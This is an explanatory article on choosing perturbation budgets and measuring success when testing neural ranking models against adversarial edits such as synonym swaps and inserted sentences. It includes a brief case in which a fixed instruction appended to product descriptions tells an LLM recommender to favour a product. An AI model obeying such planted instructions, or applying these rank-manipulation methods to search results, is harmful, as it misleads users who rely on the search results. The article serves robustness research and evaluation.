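# Choosing Perturbation Budgets When Testing the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Ranking Models

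## How ranking models are attacked and what a budget limits

A neural ranking model is a neural network that scores documents or images against a search query so that a search engine can order them. Like other neural networks, ranking models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the output. Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms, because pages that rank higher get more visitors. People who attack neural rankers have the same goal, but they make edits that are harder to notice, such as swapping in a few synonyms or adding one sentence.

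Researchers test a ranking model's robustness by attacking it themselves, with a limit on how much they may change, called the perturbation budget. Without this limit the test would mean little, because an attacker could replace an irrelevant page with a good answer to the query, and the model would be correct to rank it highly. A measured success rate applies only to the budget used in the test, since a model may withstand most one-word edits but fail under most fifty-word edits.

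### The search pipeline

Search systems usually work in two stages, according to the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The first stage must use little computation per document because it covers the whole collection, often millions of documents. A common choice is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The first stage passes a short list, typically the top 100 documents, to a re-ranker, which reads the query together with each candidate, scores each pair for relevance and sorts the list by score.

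Most re-rankers are cross-encoders, which take the query and the document as a single input text, so every word of one can affect how the network processes the other. This is accurate but slow. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of search models for patents, uses a two-stage set-up in which the re-ranker runs 100 times per query, once for each candidate.

A dense retriever can replace BM25 in the first stage. It encodes the query and the document separately as vectors and scores the pair by their dot product, s(q, d) = q · d. *Domain-Adaptive and Scalable Dense Retrieval for Content-Based Recommendation* (2026) explains that the operator can compute all document vectors in advance because they do not depend on the query. At search time, the system encodes only the query and looks up the nearest documents.

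An attack on a dense retriever tries to get a document into the candidate list. An attack on a re-ranker tries to move up a document that is already on the list. The length of the list limits how far the document can move, so with 100 candidates it can climb at most 99 places. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) re-ranked 1,000 candidates and attacked the documents in places 996 to 1,000. Their best inserted sentences raised these documents by 781 places on average.

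### The formal problem

Let d be the document that the attacker wants to promote for a query q, and let P be the set of changes, which turns d into d′. Rank 1 is the top of the list, and a document's rank is one more than the number of candidates with a higher score. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, state the attacker's task as finding a d′ such that

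Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to ‖P‖ ≤ ε and Sim(d′, d) ≥ λ.

Here ‖P‖ is the number of changed terms, ε is the budget, and Sim measures similarity in meaning or grammar, which must not fall below λ. The first line is the goal, and the two conditions are limits.

Other papers use the same letters differently. In *PRADA*, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write ε for the minimum similarity and m for the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) the attacker may change. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, λ is a weight in the sum of rank improvement and similarity that the attacker maximises, so a large enough gain in rank can offset a loss of similarity, which could not happen under a hard limit. An attack can also apply its limits less strictly than its formula states. RL-MARA, by Liu and colleagues, stops when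 it has used up its word budget, but similarity enters only as part of a reward, which ChatGPT scores during the attack's training.

Attackers' goals also vary. Bigdeli and colleagues require the document to reach rank k or better, which is much harder than raising its rank at all. An attacker may also want to demote a document, such as a competitor's product listing. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers both directions for image search. In a candidate attack, the attacker perturbs an image in the collection to raise or lower its rank. In a query attack, the attacker perturbs the image that a user submits to raise or lower the ranks of chosen candidates. These attacks need different kinds of access, since a seller can edit photographs of their own product but would have to intercept a customer's query. A query attack also disturbs the whole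 result list. In the paper's example, a query for a lamp begins to return shelves and toasters, and the paper adds a term to the attack to limit changes to the other results.

### What the attacker can see

Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would alter the score. A score-based attacker sees only each candidate's relevance score. A decision-based attacker sees only the order of the results, often just the top ones. The last two are black-box attackers, and the decision-based attacker is closest to someone outside a commercial search engine.

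Attackers who can't access the target model's gradients often train a surrogate model to imitate it. PRADA does this by sending queries to the target and treating the top result as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to choose which words to change.

An attacker's access to the ranker determines how well they can use a given budget, so comparing two attacks at the same budget is fair only if both have the same access. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, limited their attack to a single word and used the ranker's gradients to place it. They gave PRADA the same white-box access for comparison, although it was designed for the decision-based setting.

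### The kinds of budget

Budgets are measured in several units, and an attack may have to satisfy more than one budget. PRADA limits the number of changed tokens, the number of synonyms it considers for each word, and the loss of similarity. *OASIS* (2026), an attack on text classifiers, accepts a changed text only if the amount of change is at most ρ and the similarity is at least τ. Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses limits from 2/255 to 16/255 of the full range from black to white.

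| Budget | What it caps | Example | What it fails to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | The number of words the attacker edits | 25 words, in the attack by Liu and colleagues | Which words change, where they stand, and how much of a short text they make up |
| Percentage of words | Changed words as a share of the document | The cap ρ in *OASIS* | The number of edits in a long document, and their effect on its meaning |
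| Tokens inserted | The length of the added text | One sentence, in the attack by Bigdeli and colleagues | Where the text goes and what it claims |
| Passages added | The number of new texts in the collection | Up to 10% of the original number, in the survey by Liu and colleagues | The length and wording of each passage, and how many queries it affects |
| Largest change per pixel | The shift in any single pixel value | 2/255 to 16/255, in the order attack by Zhou and colleagues | How many pixels change, and how far the image's vector moves |
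| Minimum similarity | The loss of similarity to the original | The threshold λ in the formal problem | The number of edits, their fluency, and any change that the similarity measure misses |

Budgets set in words and budgets set as percentages are not interchangeable when documents differ in length. MS MARCO, a widely used test collection of web text, has a set of passages averaging 58 words and a set of full documents averaging 1,129. A budget of 25 words covers 43% of the average passage and about 2% of the average document. A budget of 5% allows three words in the passage and 56 in the document. Either unit is valid, but a success rate at 25 words measures the effect of a rewrite on passages and of a light edit on full documents.

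A word count also does not limit the form of the edit. RL-MARA's 25-word budget allows 25 scattered synonyms or up to four replacement sentences of six words each.

A token limit doesn't restrict where an attacker inserts text, although position can affect the attack's success. Bigdeli and colleagues tried their adversarial sentences at different points in each document and kept the best result. For documents that started between places 51 and 100, the best position was the very beginning in 3,134 of 5,000 cases. Of those, 72.9% reached the top ten, compared with 22.4% of the documents whose best position came after the fourth sentence or later. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups consist of different documents, and some may have been harder to promote. Bigdeli and colleagues also argue that their attack's design bounds the budget because it only adds text and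 leaves the original intact, but this doesn't limit the length of the addition.

A limit on the number of new passages can still allow many of them. One tenth of the 8.84 million passages in MS MARCO, for example, would be 884,000 new texts. This kind of limit also doesn't measure how much existing documents change, so it applies to an attacker who can publish new pages rather than one who edits a page that already ranks.

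Unlike a word count, the pixel limit allows the attacker to change every pixel at once, provided that each changes only a little. It is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε, where r is the change to the image and ε is the most that any pixel value can change. The ℓ0 norm instead counts the changed pixels, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ2 measures their overall length as a vector, so the same ε permits a different set of images under each norm.

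How well a minimum similarity score preserves a document's meaning depends on the program that measures similarity, even though setting such a minimum looks like the most direct approach. Wu and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts each text into a vector, and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction. When they overwrote part of a document with repeated query terms, a crude form of spam, the result still scored 0.88 against the original.

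### The budget, the change made and the number of queries

An attack may change fewer words than its budget allows. PRADA tries a synonym for each important word in turn and keeps it only if the document's rank improves. Wu and colleagues allowed attacks to change up to 50 tokens in each document and 20 in each passage. Simpler attacks that used the full allowance changed 13.0% of the words in documents and 24.5% in passages, while PRADA changed 4.0% and 7.8%, roughly a third of its budget in both collections. The perturbation percentage is therefore the share of words an attack actually changed, within the limit set by the budget. A graph of attack success against the budget can look quite different from one against the perturbation percentage.

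The third quantity is the number of queries the attacker may send to the target model, which real services also limit. When Zhou and colleagues tested their order attack on JD SnapShop, a Chinese retailer's image search, the service allowed each user 500 queries a day and returned only the top 50 products. They used a budget of 100 queries per attack on the live service, down from 1,000 in the laboratory.

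Some studies separate the limit on queries from the limit on changed words. *PivotAttack* (2026), another attack on text classifiers, plots success against query budgets from 50 to 500 and lists the percentage of changed words in a separate column of its results tables. In other designs, the two limits are linked. PRADA, for example, checks the document's rank with the target model after every tentative replacement, so a larger word budget also means more queries, and a rise in success could come from either.

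A small edit can also be the product of a large search, which the length of the inserted sentence doesn't show. IDEM, an earlier attack that Bigdeli and colleagues use for comparison, generates up to 500 candidate sentences for a document and inserts the best. Bigdeli and colleagues' own published procedure inserts each candidate sentence at each position, ranks every version with the ranking model and keeps the one that ranks highest, although they describe their trained sentence generator as needing no further access to the target.

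### Measuring success

Three measures appear in most studies. Suppose that a researcher attacks N documents, that document i starts at rank rᵢ and ends at rank r′ᵢ, and that 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

- Attack success rate = (1/N) Σ 1[r′ᵢ < rᵢ]
- Rank displacement = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r′ᵢ)
- Top-K rate = (1/N) Σ 1[r′ᵢ ≤ K]

Many papers call the second measure "boost". For demotion the inequality in the first formula and the sign in the second are reversed.

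The measures can differ widely for the same experiment. When RL-MARA attacked a re-ranker based on the language model BERT, with targets from the bottom five of 100 candidates, 98.9% of the documents rose, by an average of 88.1 places. Only 36.9% reached the top ten, and 9.9% reached the top five. The top-five rate is the most relevant to what users see on the first screen, while the share of documents that rose shows whether the model reacts to the edits at all.

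Papers also define attack success differently. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), which studies attacks on recommendation systems built on large language models, defines the attack success rate as the share of trials that reach rank 1 within 20 attempts. It distinguishes Success@k, which counts every target that reaches the top k, from Promote@k, which counts only targets that began outside it. Like Success@k, the top-K rate above includes documents that were already in the top K, so a document that never moved from rank 3 would count towards the top-10 rate. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing targets from ranks 30 to 60 or from the bottom five.

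The survey by Liu and colleagues adds a normalised measure, (r − r′)/r, which divides the number of places gained by the starting rank. Moves from 100 to 50 and from 10 to 5 both come to 50%, although the first gains ten times as many places.

### Why equal gains in score do not buy equal gains in rank

An edit changes the target's rank only by changing its score, and that rank also depends on the competitors' scores. If five competitors score 9, 7, 6.8, 6.6 and 5 and the target scores 4, the target starts in sixth place.

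| Target's score | Gain in score | Rank | Places climbed | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No |
| 6.7 | 2.7 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 7.1 | 3.1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 8.6 | 4.6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The target needs 2.7 points to move up the first two places. It needs only 0.4 more to move up the next two, because two competitors have close scores of 6.8 and 7. A further 1.5 points don't improve its rank, because the next competitor's score is 9. The attack success rate doesn't reflect these differences, since it counts each of the three attacks as one success.

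The attacker's access to the model also matters here. A score-based attacker would see the score rise from 7.1 to 8.6 and could keep editing towards 9, but a decision-based attacker would see only that the document stayed in second place. PRADA, a decision-based attack, keeps a replacement only when the rank improves, so it would discard the useful edit.

Karmakar and colleagues report average gains in rank and in score separately, and find that the two rise together across their experiments. Averages over many queries smooth out gaps like the one below 9. Even so, their one-word edits succeeded most often on documents around ranks 40 to 80. The researchers suggest that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, and that documents at the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. Closely spaced scores in the middle of the list would also make edits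 there succeed more often.

The uneven spacing also makes a budget harder to divide. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), an attack that promotes a document in steps past a series of higher-ranked ones, gives each step a share of the total word budget in proportion to the number of places it covers. This rule is sensible when scores are evenly spaced, but in the example above it would give the same number of words to the climb from sixth place to fourth and the climb from fourth to second, although the first needs almost seven times the gain in score.

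## What must rise with the budget and what need not

A larger budget gives the attacker more options and removes none, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Published success curves still sometimes level off or fall, because each one measures a particular attack, which rarely finds the best change its budget permits.

### Why the best attainable rank cannot worsen

Fix the model, the query q, the document d and the competing candidates. Let A(b) be the set of versions of d that the attacker may produce with budget b, for example every version with at most b changed words, including d itself. A version with at most five changed words also has at most six, so

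A(b) ⊆ A(b′) whenever b ≤ b′.

Let R*(b) be the best rank within budget b, meaning the smallest value of Rank(q, d′) over all versions d′ in A(b). Every version available at b is still available at b′, so the smallest value over the larger set can't be higher:

R*(b′) ≤ R*(b) whenever b ≤ b′.

The same argument works for demotion, with the largest rank in place of the smallest, and for images, with the pixel limit ε in place of b. It applies to each document, so it also applies to averages over documents. With the best possible attack, the attack success rate, rank displacement and top-K rate therefore cannot fall as the budget grows.

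The proof has three conditions. The budget must be a maximum, not an exact count, because the versions with exactly five changed words don't include any with exactly four. The attack's other limits must stay the same, because raising the word budget from 5 to 20 and the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 may remove options as well as add them. The model and the competing documents must also stay the same. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) covers settings where they change because the operator retrains the target model after adding documents, deleting documents, or labelling attacked documents as negative examples. A small edit before such an update and a large edit after it attack different models.

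The result rules out a fall but doesn't guarantee a rise. The curve may stay flat for a long stretch and then jump.

### The curve as a distribution of minimum budgets

For document i, let bᵢ* be the minimum successful budget, the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goal, and set it to infinity if no permitted change does. The best attack succeeds at budget b exactly when bᵢ* ≤ b, so the worst-case success rate over N documents is

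S*(b) = (1/N) Σ 1[bᵢ* ≤ b].

Worst-case success as a function of the budget is the cumulative distribution function of the minimum successful budgets. Suppose that the goal is any rise in rank and that four of five documents need 1, 2, 2 and 5 changed words. The fifth is already in first place and cannot rise, so its minimum is infinite. Worst-case success is 20% at one word, 60% at two to four words, and 80% at five or more. Both flat stretches are real properties of the model and the documents, because no document has its minimum there.

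In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define the same curve for image classifiers from the defender's side, as the share of images whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε. They recommend reporting the whole curve because two models' curves can cross. When they moved ε away from a standard benchmark's value, 17 defences tested on CIFAR-10 images shifted by at least five places in the robustness ranking.

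Researchers can seldom compute the true minimum. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give two common definitions of robustness: the worst loss within a fixed budget and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. They note that both are usually intractable to compute exactly. With word substitutions, the number of possible changes quickly becomes too large to check. If each word in a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO, has ten synonyms, there are 580 ways to replace one word, 165,300 ways to replace two, about 31 million ways to replace three and more than 10²⁰ ways to replace ten.

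An actual attack finds some successful change for document i, of size b̂ᵢ, which can't be smaller than the true minimum bᵢ*. The measured curve uses b̂ᵢ in place of bᵢ*, so it lies on or below S*(b) at every budget. Measured success is therefore a lower bound on worst-case success, and low measured success can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

For the same model and documents, an attack's success rate at one word budget is a lower bound on worst-case success at any larger budget that permits the same kind of edit. Karmakar and colleagues reached up to 91% success with one-word edits, so an attack with a 25-word budget that scored 80% in the same setting would have missed successful edits that the one-word attack found.

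### Measuring the minimum

Some attacks search for the smallest successful change. One run per item gives the whole curve, since the researcher can count the items whose smallest successful change is at or below each budget. Other attacks take the budget as an input and look for the most damaging change within it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search on ε for each image with these attacks, repeatedly halving the range that could contain the smallest successful value.

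Binary search works only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger budget. For example, an attack on a document might succeed with one word, fail with two and three, and succeed again with four. A search between zero and four words tests two first and, because the attack fails there, rules out all smaller budgets. It then reports a minimum of four words, even though the attack could succeed with one. Testing each budget in turn takes more computation but avoids this error.

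If failed attacks are counted as ending at the step limit, the average step count depends on that limit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes word-swapping attacks that run for up to 512 edit steps, and it records the number of steps to success, or 512 for a failure. Raising the limit to 1,024 would raise the average even if no more attacks succeeded. A success curve drawn from the step counts alone would also jump to 100% at step 512. The study also records whether each attack succeeded, so failures can be told apart from successes at the last step.

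### Checks for a flawed attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget and treating any fall in success as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. Their checklist includes verifying that success "strictly increases", which is more than the proof supports. A correct curve can be flat, and must be once it reaches 100%. They also recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can replace an image with one from another class. A limit of half the pixel range is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

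If a ranking model scores each document separately, an attack that can rewrite the whole document should always be able to reach rank 1. It can copy the text of the top result, and the model must give both documents the same score, so they tie for first place. The argument is weaker for an attack that can only add text, since the document's original words remain and may lower its score. The argument doesn't apply when the rewritten document must keep a minimum similarity to its original version, however many words the attacker may change.

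Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, applied these checks to a published image defence. In the defence's own evaluation, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a distortion of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0, and no attack succeeded more than 30% of the time even at 2.0, twice the full pixel range. Carlini then built a stronger attack that cut the defence's robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%.

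A flat curve is harder to interpret than a falling one. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, success rises with the budget for every method, and one attack goes from 27% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, found almost no change between 2/255 and 32/255. Against convolutional networks, white-box success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, and black-box success between 75.5% and 79.0%. The study concludes that success and perturbation size measure different things. That is reasonable for the vision transformers it also tested, where white-box success was already at least 99.5% and could hardly rise further. For the convolutional networks, about 6% of white-box attacks still failed at the largest budget, and following Carlini and colleagues' checks would mean trying a stronger attack on those images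 before accepting the plateau.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong either. Carlini and colleagues describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and a weak attack can improve steadily with the budget while missing most of the successful changes at each budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests for weak attacks directly by planting an adversarial example. For each image, the test samples slightly changed versions well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit, then trains a new final layer that separates the two groups perfectly. The modified network has at least one adversarial example within the budget, so an adequate attack should find one. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences,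 and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

### Edits that the attack is forced to make

The simplest reason for a curve to fall is that the attack must use its whole budget. In the earlier example, the competitors score 9, 7, 6.8, 6.6 and 5, and the target starts in sixth place with a score of 4. Suppose the first edit raises the target's score to 7.1, putting it in second place. With a budget of two words, the attack has to make another edit, and the best word it can find lowers the score to 6.5. Four competitors now score higher, so the target drops to fifth.

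A larger budget can lower one measure while leaving another unchanged. Here it cut the rank displacement from four places to one and pushed the target out of the top three, but the attack success rate stayed the same because the target still rose from sixth place to fifth.

Image attacks can have the same problem. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. The gradient describes the model's behaviour only near the original image, so a step of 32/255 may overshoot a region where a step of 4/255 would have succeeded.

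### Too little search for a larger space

An attack can do worse at a larger budget, even if it is allowed to make fewer edits, because it has more possibilities to search. With 1,000 queries, an attacker can try all 580 one-word replacements in the passage above, but only 0.6% of the two-word replacements. If the attack samples from the whole space, it will spend nearly all its queries on two-word edits and may miss the one-word edit that works. *DeRAG* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this for added text. With a fixed number of iterations, tokens beyond the fifth either barely helped the attack or made it worse.

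Carlini and colleagues note that gradient attacks on images generally need a number of steps that grows in proportion to the permitted distortion and shrinks as the step size grows. An attack that takes ten steps of 1/255 can't move any pixel by more than 10/255, so its results at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 will be the same apart from chance, however robust the model is.

Doubling the number of iterations and checking whether success rises can show whether an attack has converged. At a budget of 8/255 on common image datasets, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. The doubling check is most useful at the largest budget, where an attack is most likely to stop before it converges.

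### Overfitting to a surrogate

A black-box attacker who follows a surrogate's gradients may find edits that work only on the surrogate. The surrogate that Wu and colleagues train for PRADA learns how the target ranks documents for the training queries, but it may not learn how an unusual word changes the target's score. A larger budget lets the attack add more edits that exploit such differences, so the surrogate's score for the edited document can keep rising while the target's score falls.

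The quality of the surrogate affects how well the attack works. Liu and colleagues trained one surrogate on queries from MS MARCO, the collection they attacked, and another on queries from Natural Questions. The second surrogate scored 25.7% lower on MRR@10, which measures how close to the top a ranker puts the first relevant result. The attack that used it was less effective but still worked.

The best-known evidence of overfitting comes from varying the amount of search in attacks on image classifiers. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) held ε at 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale and increased the number of iterations from one to ten. A standard iterative attack gradually became less successful against models it had not used. Success stayed high for a version with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. By contrast, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse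 Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that several kinds of attack without momentum improved with more iterations, usually peaking at around 50 and then levelling off.

Larger perturbations can also transfer better. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of adversarial images that also fooled a second model by more than 20%, but increased the number that fooled the original model by less than 1%. Overfitting is therefore one possible explanation for a falling black-box curve, and plotting the surrogate's success at the same budgets can test it. If the surrogate's curve rises while the target's falls, the edits are failing to transfer. If both fall, the search is more likely the problem.

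### Filters, input limits and the first stage

A study may count an attack as successful only if the edited document also passes a spam or grammar filter. Suppose five-word edits promote 60% of documents and 95% of the edited documents pass the filter, while fifty-word edits promote 90% and only half pass. If passing is independent of promotion, overall success falls from 57% to 45% with the larger budget. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) reports that relaxing a limit on fluency made its attack more effective but easier for a spam detector to catch. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that when a defence includes a detector, an attack must succeed against both the model and the detector, yet many evaluations use attacks that ignore the detector.

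Input limits can have a similar effect. BERT-based re-rankers commonly read at most 512 tokens and discard the rest, as *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) explains. If a document already fills this space, adding 100 tokens at the start pushes its last 100 tokens past the limit. The score may drop if those tokens included the passage that best matched the query. Text added at the end never reaches the model, so a larger budget there does not change the score.

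An edit designed for the re-ranker can also make the first stage drop the document. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* tested this on MS MARCO documents with PRADA, which improved the re-ranker's rank for 96.7% of its targets. However, a dense retriever failed to return 38.6% of the edited documents. It also failed to return 22.1% of those edited with PAT, which adds a short trigger text. PRADA's success across both stages can't exceed 61.4% if an evaluation counts the missing documents as failures, but the results won't show this loss if the evaluation excludes them.

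Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, found a similar loss in a product search system that passes its top results to a language model, which then recommends products. One of their attacks appends a fixed instruction telling the model to favour the product. When they kept the candidate list fixed, this attack moved products from tenth place to an average of 3.84, the best result of the seven attacks they tried. When they re-indexed the edited descriptions and ran the whole search, only 59.3% of the products stayed in the retriever's top ten. They attribute this to the added text diluting the parts of the description that match the query. Across all seven attacks, about 80% of the products that started in tenth place, and so had little margin, stayed in the top ten, compared with 88.5% of those that started sixth.

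Both studies compare edited documents with the originals but don't gradually increase the edit size, so they establish the mechanism without measuring a decline in success as the budget grows. The proof still holds if success means passing every stage, because a small edit that passes the filter and the first stage is still allowed under a larger budget. Success falls when the attack chooses its edits using only the re-ranker's response.

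### Goals that involve several items

When one edit must work for many queries, making it more effective for some can make it less effective for others. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* found that adversarial text optimised for a set of queries was less effective than text optimised for a single query.

Trade-offs of this kind can make a curve fall when the attack optimises one quantity and the evaluator reports another. Suppose an attacker wants to improve a document's average rank over two queries. With a small budget, the best edit gives ranks of 10 and 40, an average of 25. A larger budget allows an edit that gives 15 and 15. The average improves to 15, consistent with the proof, but the share of queries with the document in the top ten falls from one half to zero. An attack that optimised the top-ten rate would have kept the first edit.

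Image search has goals of this type too. The order attack by Zhou and colleagues is meant to put several chosen products in a particular order, and on the live shopping service it could succeed only while they all stayed among the visible results.

### Sampling noise

A small fall in the success rate may be due to chance, especially if the researchers draw new documents for each budget. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* attacked nine documents for each of 200 queries, or 1,800 in all, in its first-stage test. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for that sample is 1.2 percentage points if the documents are independent. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of 1.7 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 3.3 points in 95% of comparisons.

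However, documents for the same query share competitors and may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all nine documents for a query have the same outcome, the sample is equivalent to only 200 independent observations, and the 95% range widens to almost ten points.

Using the same documents at every budget removes most of this noise and lets the evaluator count reversals, meaning documents that the attack promoted at a small budget but not at a larger one. A perfect attack has no reversals, so counting them can expose a weak search even where the curve looks normal. For example, success can rise from 60% to 65% while the attack loses 8% of the documents and gains 13%. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend reporting success for each example, so that the evaluator can combine the best results of different attacks.

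### Keeping the best result

An evaluator can restore monotonicity by letting the attacker use less than the full budget and keep the best version found so far. The table continues the example with a third edit that raises the target's score to 9.2, but only if the second edit is already in place, as might happen when the two words form a phrase.

| Word budget | Score after spending it all | Rank after spending it all | Best rank so far |
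|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 1 | 1 |

The last column can't get worse, because each entry is the minimum of a list that only grows. An attack that keeps the best version can still build on edits that don't help. Here it saves the one-word version, continues past the second edit, and finds the phrase that takes the target to first place. An attack that rejected every unhelpful edit would stay at 7.1 and never reach that phrase.

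In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) use this approach for image attacks that aim at a set amount of distortion. They run each attack several times with different distortion targets, count an image as a success if any run fools the model, and record the smallest distortion that did so. The success rate at distortion D is the share of images with a recorded distortion of D or less, so it cannot fall as D increases. Scionis and colleagues extend this to multiple attacks by keeping the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in their collection finds for each image.

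The extra runs use more queries. An evaluator who tests budgets of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 words and keeps the best result so far gives the attacker one search at the first budget and five by the last. If the attack involves random choices, five searches at one word might also have raised success. Giving every budget the same total number of queries separates the effect of more words from the effect of more attempts. Keeping the best result doesn't strengthen the search itself, so the corrected curve is still only a lower bound on worst-case success.

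### Attackers who cannot see the resulting rank

An attacker can keep the best version only if they know which one it is. Suppose an attacker can consult only a surrogate, which scores the one-word version at 7.0 and the two-word version at 7.4. The attacker publishes the two-word version, and the real model ranks it fifth. The evaluator can see that the one-word version would have ranked second, but recording that result would credit the attacker with information they didn't have.

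Zhang and colleagues make this distinction in their tests. They let a white-box attacker try several distortion targets, but allow only one target per attack when the real model is private and the attacker has to work from a similar one.

Whether an attack's success rate rises or falls with the budget can depend on what the attacker knows. Suppose one-word edits promote 60 of 100 documents and five-word edits promote 50, including 15 that the one-word edits failed to promote.

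| What the attacker knows | Successes with a one-word limit | Successes with a five-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about results, and always spends the limit | 60 | 50 |
| The average success of each edit size | 60 | 60 |
| The resulting rank of every version | 60 | 75 |

The attacker in the middle row can't tell which documents need the longer edit but has learned from similar models that short edits work better on average, so it changes one word even when five words are allowed. The attacker in the last row tries both sizes on each document and keeps whichever works.

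The fall from 60 to 50 correctly describes the first attacker, and an operator who expects only such attackers could reasonably use it to estimate the harm. But it isn't evidence that the model resists five-word edits better than one-word edits, since at least 75 of the documents have a successful edit within the five-word limit. A website owner who can publish a page, wait for the search engine to re-index it and check its new position belongs somewhere between the last two rows, depending on how many versions they have time to try.

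## Experiments that change words in an existing document

Later word-level attacks are often compared with PRADA, which replaces words with synonyms. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on BERT re-rankers trained on MS MARCO, using 200 queries for documents and 200 for passages. For each query, they attacked nine results, one from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100. This gave them 1,800 targets in each collection.

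PRADA raised the rankings of 96.7% of the documents with a limit of 50 tokens, and 91.4% of the passages with a limit of 20. It changed about 15 words per document and six per passage, or about a third of each limit. In one example, swaps such as "currently" for "today" and "helpful" for "useful" moved a page about Japan's government from 60th to 35th place.

### What PRADA's success rate counts

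Wu and colleagues gave the same limits to simpler attacks and to versions of PRADA with parts removed.

| Attack | Documents raised (limit of 50) | Passages raised (limit of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words in place of the first words | 65.9% | 9.3% |
| Random words in place of the last words | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| Repeated query terms | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| PRADA with random directions | 94.7% | 90.2% |
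| PRADA without its synonym list and rank check | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| PRADA with random directions and without its synonym list and rank check | 5.8% | 10.6% |

The "directions" in the table come from the surrogate model, whose gradients determine which words to replace and the direction in which to move each word's vector. PRADA then chooses the synonym closest to the moved vector. Using random directions lowered its success rate by only one or two percentage points. Replacing randomly chosen words lowered it more, to 86.1% for documents and 87.1% for passages.

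Removing the last step of the attack made a much larger difference. The experiment removed the synonym list together with the rank check, which rejects any replacement that doesn't raise the document's rank, so it can't separate their effects. The rank check probably explains most of the difference, though, because a synonym list mainly restricts the attacker's choice of words.

Until PRADA accepts its first edit, it tries each synonym in the original document, so the rank check ensures that the first accepted edit raises the document by itself. The published algorithm therefore implies that every document PRADA promoted, 96.7% of the total, had a successful one-word edit. Later edits can raise a document further, but the attacks would have succeeded just as often if they had stopped after one accepted replacement. The limit of 50 affects the success rate only by setting how many words PRADA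 may try to replace.

Wu and colleagues later ran PRADA with the target model's gradients instead of the surrogate's. The attack's success rate rose from 96.7% to 96.8% for documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% for passages. They describe these white-box results as an upper bound for PRADA. Other attacks can still do better within the same word limit, as repeating query terms did on passages.

### Raising the limit from 10 to 60 words

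Wu and colleagues also varied the limit on attacked words in MS MARCO documents, from 10 to 60 in steps of ten. They write in the preprint that "SS and PP", semantic similarity and perturbation percentage, increase with the limit. They conclude from this that attacking more words makes a rise in rank more likely, and then add that a higher limit should reduce similarity. "SS" is therefore almost certainly a mistake for "SR", the success rate. The 2023 journal version repeats the wording.

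The paper plots these results without listing the success rate at each limit, but it reports that PRADA succeeded more often than repeated query terms at every limit. PRADA raised 96.7% of the documents with a limit of 50 words, so increasing the limit to 60 could add at most 3.3 percentage points.

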